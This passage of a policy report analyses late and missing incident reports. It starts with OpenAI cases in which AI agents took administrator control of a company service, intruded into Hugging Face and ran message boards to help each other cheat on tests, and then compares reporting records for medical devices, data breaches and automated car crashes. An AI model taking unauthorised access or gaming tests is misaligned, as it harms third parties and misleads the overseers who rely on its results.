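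An authority could also argue that the five days began on 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of one of its own services. If that was already a serious cybersecurity breach, the report was due by 10 July, the day before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. OpenAI could reply that it took the service offline the same day and that no customer data were affected. That is a reasonable defence, because the Code's example of a serious breach, the theft of a model's weights, is much more serious. But only a report made by 10 July would have been early enough to help prevent the intrusion.

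OpenAI also may not count as the provider, under the AI Act, of the research model that did most of the damage, because it never placed that model on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part in the intrusion. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the duty to report didn't apply. Developers test their most capable models before selling them, so this argument could exclude from reporting the incidents that authorities most need to hear about.

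The wiki incident mainly took up a volunteer's time, which is hard to describe as serious harm to property. But in both the wiki and Hugging Face incidents, agents set up message boards to help each other cheat on tests. OpenAI therefore arguably had to describe the wiki incident as part of a related pattern in its Hugging Face report, even if it didn't have to report it separately. The spokesperson told Reuters that the two incidents were unrelated, which makes sense in a technical account of one intrusion but is less convincing in a report to the AI Office, which wants to know whether a behaviour recurs.

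The Commission received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. If OpenAI sent the report voluntarily, no deadline applied. If the 15-day limit applied and OpenAI knew by 22 June, the report was due by 7 July. The date the report arrived would show whether OpenAI told the Commission about the wiki before it was in the news, but wouldn't be enough to show whether OpenAI broke the rules.

### Proposed reforms

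Arnold and Llerena want state laws to require reports of stolen models, loss of control, and events that reveal failures in a developer's safeguards or unexpected model abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, even when no harm has occurred. The laws would also cover models that a developer uses only internally. Agencies could adjust the rules as they learn which events matter, and investigate when a first report leaves questions unanswered.

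Such a law could have covered the wiki. With a 15-day limit and discovery by 22 June, a state agency would have received a report by 7 July, four days before the intrusion into Hugging Face. The agency might not have understood what a strange wiki meant for a company on another continent. But it could have asked whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour elsewhere, and the team that had noticed the message board in May could have answered.

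To limit the burden of reporting, Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company send a simple first notice when a fast report would interfere with its response, and give the details once it has resolved the incident. Developers could report less urgent events periodically, sometimes in combined and anonymised form. They also want states to share what they learn with the federal government and with allies. The AI Act already allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries under an agreement.

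They would accept slower reports for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach. That is sensible for reports to a state agency, which can't contain an intrusion, but not for notices to the victim, who needs to know at once which credentials to replace and which logs to keep. They ask how quickly OpenAI alerted the affected companies and propose that governments be able to warn vulnerable ones, but they don't propose a deadline for the developer to warn companies directly.

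### Official inquiries

California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, according to The Next Web, and 15 states had already demanded that evidence be preserved. That demand could be important because the main open questions are who at OpenAI knew what on which day, and the answers are in tickets and chat messages that companies often delete on a schedule.

An official inquiry could also go beyond the limits OpenAI set for its outside reviewers. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion", which makes it hard for such a group to press the company. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was concerned about the review's limited scope.

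Casar and another member of Congress, Pat Ryan, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. When the Commission confirmed in September that it had a report on the wiki, Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. The members of Congress had asked in a letter, which a company can decline to answer, whereas the AI Office can impose fines.

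## How often notices are late or missing

Reporters and outside researchers worked out the dates of the OpenAI incidents because the events were unusual. Most late notices don't get that attention, and the AI laws are too new to have produced statistics. The best evidence on how often notices are late or missing comes from older rules that require reporting of medical device failures, personal data breaches and car crashes.

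### Medical devices

In the US, a medical device manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after learning that its device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 4.4 million such reports, which the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. It compares the date each manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

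| Time from the manufacturer's awareness to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* puts the number of late reports at over 1.2 million, but that figure includes the reports with missing or invalid dates. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, or 16% of the reports with usable dates.

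Two thirds of these late reports took more than six months. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for over half of the late reports. This suggests that a few companies had a broken process or chose to wait, though a company that sells millions of devices will also file more reports of every kind.

About 7% of reports of deaths were demonstrably late, compared with 14% of reports of malfunctions, so manufacturers may prioritize the worst events. But among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices. Many of the devices with large numbers of late reports, such as infusion pumps and glucose monitors, were important to patients' care.

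The study relies on dates that manufacturers supplied, so a late report would look on time if the company entered too late a date for when it learned of the event. The researchers also couldn't measure how many patients the delays harmed. Some harm is likely, because the FDA's safety communications on devices most often start from these reports, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory*.

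### Personal-data breaches

Britain kept the GDPR's 72-hour limit after leaving the EU. In Australia, an organisation must take all reasonable steps to assess a suspected breach within 30 days, and must then notify the regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable if serious harm is likely.

| Breach reports | Period measured | Share within it |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 32,541 reports since 2019 | 72 hours | 63% |
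| UK, first quarter of 2024, 2,970 reports | 72 hours | 62% |
| Australia, six months in 2021 | 30 days | 72% |
| Australia, first half of 2025, 532 reports | 30 days | Over 75% |

The longer UK series comes from Mishcon de Reya's *More than one third of personal data breaches reported late to ICO*, and the 2024 figure comes from Fieldings Porter's *ICO statistics on data security incidents*. Lexology's *Latest OAIC data breach report* gives the older Australian figure, and Pinsent Masons gives the newer one.

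The UK figures probably overstate lateness a little. According to the Information Commissioner's Office, ICO (2024), its system requires a time of discovery, so staff enter midnight if an organisation gives only the date. If a company discovers a breach at 15:00 on Monday, reports it at 10:00 on Thursday and gives only the date of discovery, the system would show 82 hours instead of 67. The ICO also moves some cases to a separate system, so its published data leave out some of the larger and more serious breaches.

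The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) measures notification time from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, not from when it decides that the incident is reportable (*Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024*, 2025). This is useful because counting from the decision would leave out the time the organisation spent deciding.

Washington State's figures are less useful for measuring lateness. Companies there must notify residents within 30 days of discovering a breach, and also the attorney general if it affects more than 500 residents. The Washington State Attorney General's Office received 279 such notices in the year to July 2024, and companies sent 11.6 million to residents, according to its *2024 Data Breach Report* (2024). The office also tracks the "life cycle" of a breach, which its web page defines as the days from the start of the breach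 until the company has restored the integrity of its system. This measure excludes the time taken to notify, so a company could contain a breach in two days, wait three months to tell anyone, and still record a short life cycle.

### Crashes of automated cars

The long-running record most similar to AI incident reporting covers car crashes. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes while an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system is on, or shortly after it turns off. This requirement is a useful comparison because the companies, like many AI vendors, collect much of their evidence automatically.

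In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. NHTSA (2025) noted that many of them had arrived in a single batch. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed the problem.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), an October letter to Tesla, lists more than 100 reports that may have been late. NHTSA first asks when Tesla received notice of each crash, which could decide the case because the one- or five-day deadline runs from notice. If a car's data never reached the right database, Tesla could argue that it had no notice until it searched its older data, and that it then reported on time. NHTSA seems to have anticipated this argument. Where Tesla gave an internal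 data review as the source of a report, the agency asks for the date the first employee was notified of the crash. It also asks for a history of system outages and an explanation of sources such as "Employee Verbal Notification".

Some crashes may never produce a report. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators point out that a crash can be severe enough to destroy the equipment that sends the data. A company that relied on automatic reports alone would miss some of the worst crashes. In its letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla why it did not report a crash that killed four people, which the agency learned of from a newspaper. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as evidence that the system was off.

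A report can also be on time and still mislead. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just struck, then dragged her about six metres. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA were on time but left out the dragging, an omission that filing dates alone would not reveal. In 2024, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

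### Delays that began at a hand-over

Official statistics rarely show where in a supply chain a delay began. The OAIC, for example, normally counts all notifications about one incident as one, which avoids double counting. But if a software supplier's breach leads to reports from 50 customers, the main figures don't show which customers were late or how long the supplier took to tell them. IDM's *Data breach report highlights supply chain risks* reports that most breaches in Australia that affected several organisations started with a cloud or software provider.

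Blackbaud sells software that charities, universities and hospitals use to keep donor records. It discovered an intrusion in May 2020 and told its customers on 16 July, about eight weeks later. Many of those customers then had to assess the breach and warn their own donors. Blackbaud also said in its July notice that the intruder had not taken bank account details or social security numbers. Its staff learned within days that this was wrong for some customers, but the company didn't correct the statement publicly until late September. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later fined it $3 million for misleading disclosures.

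Criminals tricked hotel staff in the United Arab Emirates into giving them access to Booking.com's booking system, and they reached the data of more than 4,000 guests. Booking.com heard about the breach from a hotel. The Dutch data-protection authority found that the company knew of it on 13 January 2019 but didn't report it until 7 February, 22 days after the deadline, and fined it €475,000. A similar delay could occur if a deployer reports an AI failure to its account manager at the vendor and the message takes weeks to reach the vendor's security or legal staff.

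In March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment information. OpenAI announced the fault publicly within days, but the Italian authority never received a notice. In December 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, including the failure to notify it of the breach. OpenAI challenged the fine in court, so the case is weaker evidence than the other two. It still illustrates that announcing a breach publicly does not fulfil the separate duty to report it to an authority.

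Suppliers sometimes don't disclose who their customers are, and until they do, nobody else can warn those customers. After a ransomware attack on an IT service provider, Australian authorities had to use formal powers to get the company's client list, according to iTnews' *Australian authorities tire of excuses, delays on data breach disclosure*. King & Wood Mallesons' *Lessons from where you don't want to be* explains that the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner can demand information even before anyone has formally notified it of a breach. The laws on AI incidents rely mostly on the company's own report to start the process.

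### How little anyone counts for AI

Nothing comparable exists for AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mostly on news stories, gives the dates of each incident and of the articles about it, but has no standard field for when the developer, vendor or deployer found out. Researchers can therefore work out how long an incident took to reach the press, but not how long a company knew about it before disclosing it. In the case of the wiki that OpenAI's agents used, the incident took over three months to reach the press, and how long the company knew before disclosing it is still in dispute.

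California's first annual summary is due in January 2027, and ENISA's first report on trends may not appear until 2028. The laws behind them don't require either one to show how long companies took to report incidents, although the authorities could calculate this if they collected the right dates.

Surveys fill some of the gap, but not very reliably. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, reported in 2026 that about half of the organisations it surveyed had held back from reporting an AI security breach because they feared a backlash. The company benefits if its customers believe that AI breaches are common and hidden. The answers also don't show whether the organisations broke any rule. A manager could have answered yes after choosing not to publish a blog post about a minor breach, or after illegally withholding a report from an authority.

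### Why notices are late

Companies often learn of a failure late, and the legal deadlines don't include that time. In the Australian figures for 2021, organisations identified more than 80% of attacks and human errors within 30 days, but only 61% of system faults (errors in a technical or business process without a direct human mistake). Another 30% of system faults took over a year to identify. An AI model that gets worse after an update resembles a system fault more than an attack.

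Others have the facts but misclassify them. Twitter's contractor labelled a privacy fault "low risk", and OpenAI treated its agents' use of the wiki as a research matter. DPP Law, a British law firm, didn't consider its loss of access to personal data to be a breach, and it reported the incident 43 days after becoming aware of it. The ICO fined the firm £60,000 in 2025. Such errors are probably more likely with AI incidents, because "serious incident" and "critical safety incident" are newer terms than "data breach" and staff have seen fewer examples.

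Delays caused by waiting for certainty are well documented in Australia. iTnews' *OAIC finds 'multiple' Australian companies downplaying data breaches* reports the regulator's finding that organisations were increasingly taking "much longer than 30 days" to assess breaches, then delaying further before notifying the people affected. Time spent verifying events may also explain the late device reports. Mishcon de Reya defends some of this caution because 72 hours that include a weekend leave little time to establish what happened and whether it could hurt anyone. King & Wood Mallesons suggests that companies notify by default instead of waiting until they are sure.

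The delay that suppliers cause is harder to estimate. Mixpanel took sixteen days to give OpenAI the affected data, and Blackbaud's customers waited about eight weeks, but these cases are known because they were large. Kind, Australia's privacy commissioner, describes a smaller case in *Latest Notifiable Data Breach statistics for January to June 2025*. A developer working on an Australian government agency's website ran a script without permission and made private documents public. The agency acted as soon as it found out. Kind advises organisations to settle in their contracts who will assess the harm, who will provide information and who will notify people. Her office thinks people should generally be notified by the organisation with the most direct relationship with them, which in the hiring example would be the bank.

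The evidence is weakest for fear of liability, because few companies admit to it. The device study couldn't establish whether manufacturers had knowingly withheld reports. ITPro's *New FOI data reveals how businesses blundered before GDPR* says companies filed nearly half of their reports on a Thursday or Friday, and relays a suspicion that they timed them to avoid publicity. But if reports were spread evenly over the working week, 40% would fall on those two days, so the excess is small, and a company that discovers a breach on Monday may need until Thursday to write it up.

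These causes need different remedies. Better monitoring helps with late detection, and a lawyer on call helps with classification. A contract deadline set in hours helps when the supplier already knows about the incident. None of these does much when a company has decided not to notify.

### Whether shorter deadlines help

Companies seem to report faster when the legal deadline is shorter. In the UK, 62% or 63% of reports arrived within the three-day limit, while about a quarter of Australian reports took more than 30 days. But the two countries' figures cover different breaches. Australia requires a report only if serious harm is likely, and such cases take longer to assess. In the UK, 18% of the incidents in early 2024 were emails sent to the wrong person, which a company can usually describe in an afternoon, and half of all incidents affected fewer than ten people.

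Reporting also became faster in the UK after the 72-hour limit took effect in 2018. ITPro's figures, from a freedom-of-information request, show that before then financial firms took an average of 16 days to report a breach, legal firms 20 and general businesses 27. Most reports now arrive within three days. This is good evidence that the GDPR sped up reporting, but not that the short limit alone did so. The law also made reporting compulsory for most organisations and raised the possible fines. It brought in many small breaches that companies would previously have kept to themselves, and these are quick to report.

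A 2011 study by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared US states before and after they adopted breach-notification laws, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. The study did not test whether a shorter deadline for notices reduces harm further.

Washington's attorney general wants the state to cut its notification deadline from 30 days to three, and cites a 2006 survey for the Federal Trade Commission. Among victims who took six months or more to discover that someone was misusing their information, 30% had to spend at least $1,000, compared with 10% of those who found out sooner. In the slower group, 32% resolved their problems within ten hours, compared with 69% in the faster group.

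These differences are large, but they compare people who discovered a theft in different months, and those who discovered it late may also have suffered more complicated fraud. The differences therefore don't show what would change if a letter arrived on day three instead of day 30. The office also reports, from the 2011 study, that losses are 21% lower when people detect the theft within a week and 65% lower when they detect it within a year. Slower detection would be unlikely to save more, so the two percentages probably use different comparisons and shouldn't appear side by side.

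The attorney general's comparison with the GDPR is also imperfect. The GDPR's 72-hour limit applies to reports to an authority, which can accept an incomplete form and wait for corrections. Washington's three-day limit would apply to letters to the people affected, which a company can't send until it knows whose data it lost. A short limit for notifying the authority and a slightly longer one for notifying individuals would avoid this problem.

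A shorter deadline would do little about the worst delays. There is no reason to think that the 400,000 device reports that took more than six months would have arrived sooner if the FDA had allowed ten days instead of 30. A shorter deadline would also hardly have sped up OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face, because most of that delay came before the alert. Regulators could gain more by pursuing the few companies with very long delays. This would be fairly easy for devices, since three manufacturers account for so many of the late reports.

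Enforcement has often been light. Mishcon de Reya found that the ICO had issued no fines for late notification when it wrote, although the data contained about 12,000 late reports. Some of those may have been lawful, because the rule requires notification within 72 hours only where feasible. The DPP Law fine came later and covered security failings as well as the late report.

### Fast reports and full reports

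Early reports contain errors. Washington's office says that companies often send it incomplete notices and may add new facts months later. It revised its count of residents affected in 2023 from 4.06 million to 4.52 million, an increase of about 11%. In its 2024 data, six of the 217 notices about cyberattacks didn't give enough information to identify the type of attack.

An error of that size doesn't justify waiting. An authority can respond in almost the same way whether it is told of 4.06 million people or 4.52 million. The people missing from the first count lose time, but they would have lost at least as much if the company had finished counting before telling anyone.

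A notice that wrongly reassures people does more harm than one that leaves out a number. Blackbaud's customers might have told donors that their bank details were safe, and those donors would then have had no reason to check their accounts. Cruise's reports left out the fact that mattered most for judging the car's behaviour after the crash. A company that doesn't know whether an intruder took bank details should say so in its first notice. Blackbaud had eight weeks to prepare and was still wrong about the bank details, so taking longer doesn't guarantee an accurate notice.

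Mishcon de Reya points out that premature notices also have drawbacks. If a vendor tells 80 banks that its hiring tool may discriminate and the pattern turns out to be chance, the banks may have needlessly stopped recruiting for a week. The vendor can reduce this risk by stating how strong the evidence is and when it will know more. It can also send the early notice only to customers and the authority, and wait for better evidence before contacting applicants.

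Whether to send an incomplete report depends on what its recipient can do with it. A hospital can switch off a faulty ward alarm after reading a single sentence, so the notice should go out at once. A regulator that wants to compare failures across an industry needs the cause and the model version, and can usually wait a few weeks for them. Staged reports are therefore better than a single deadline for everything, as long as somebody checks that the later stages arrive. The ICO generally bases its published breach data on the first report and doesn't add what it learns afterwards, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether companies completed their reports.

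### Reports that nobody files

All of these percentages are based on filed reports. The ICO says that its data contain only incidents that organisations discovered and then reported. The late-notice figures therefore leave out breaches that nobody noticed or that a company hid.

An on-time rate based only on the reports a regulator receives can make a bad system look good. Suppose that 100 reportable incidents occur, and companies report 60 on time, 20 late and 20 never. The regulator receives 80 reports and calculates that 75% were on time, when the true figure is 60%. If stricter enforcement then leads companies to report 10 of the 20 missing incidents, but late, the calculated rate falls to 67% even though the regulator knows about more incidents.

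Penalties for lateness can also discourage a company that has missed its deadline from filing at all, because filing reveals the missed deadline, while staying silent may never be penalized. Regulators can reduce the incentive to stay silent by punishing concealment much more heavily than delay, and by being more lenient with companies that report late without being asked.

In a supply chain, one missing notice can prevent many others. If a developer did not disclose a breach affecting 300 banks, the banks might never learn of it, and 300 reports could go unfiled without being counted as late.

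Regulators can find missing reports only by comparing the reports they receive with a source that doesn't depend on the company. NHTSA did this when it asked Tesla about a crash it had read about in a newspaper. In an editorial published with the device study, researchers called on regulators to look for harm in routine health care data instead of relying on manufacturers to report it. An AI regulator could compare developers' reports with complaints from vendors, the logs of large deployers and public incident databases. If several hospitals had recorded the same fault in the same week and their vendor had reported nothing, the regulator could ask the vendor about it.
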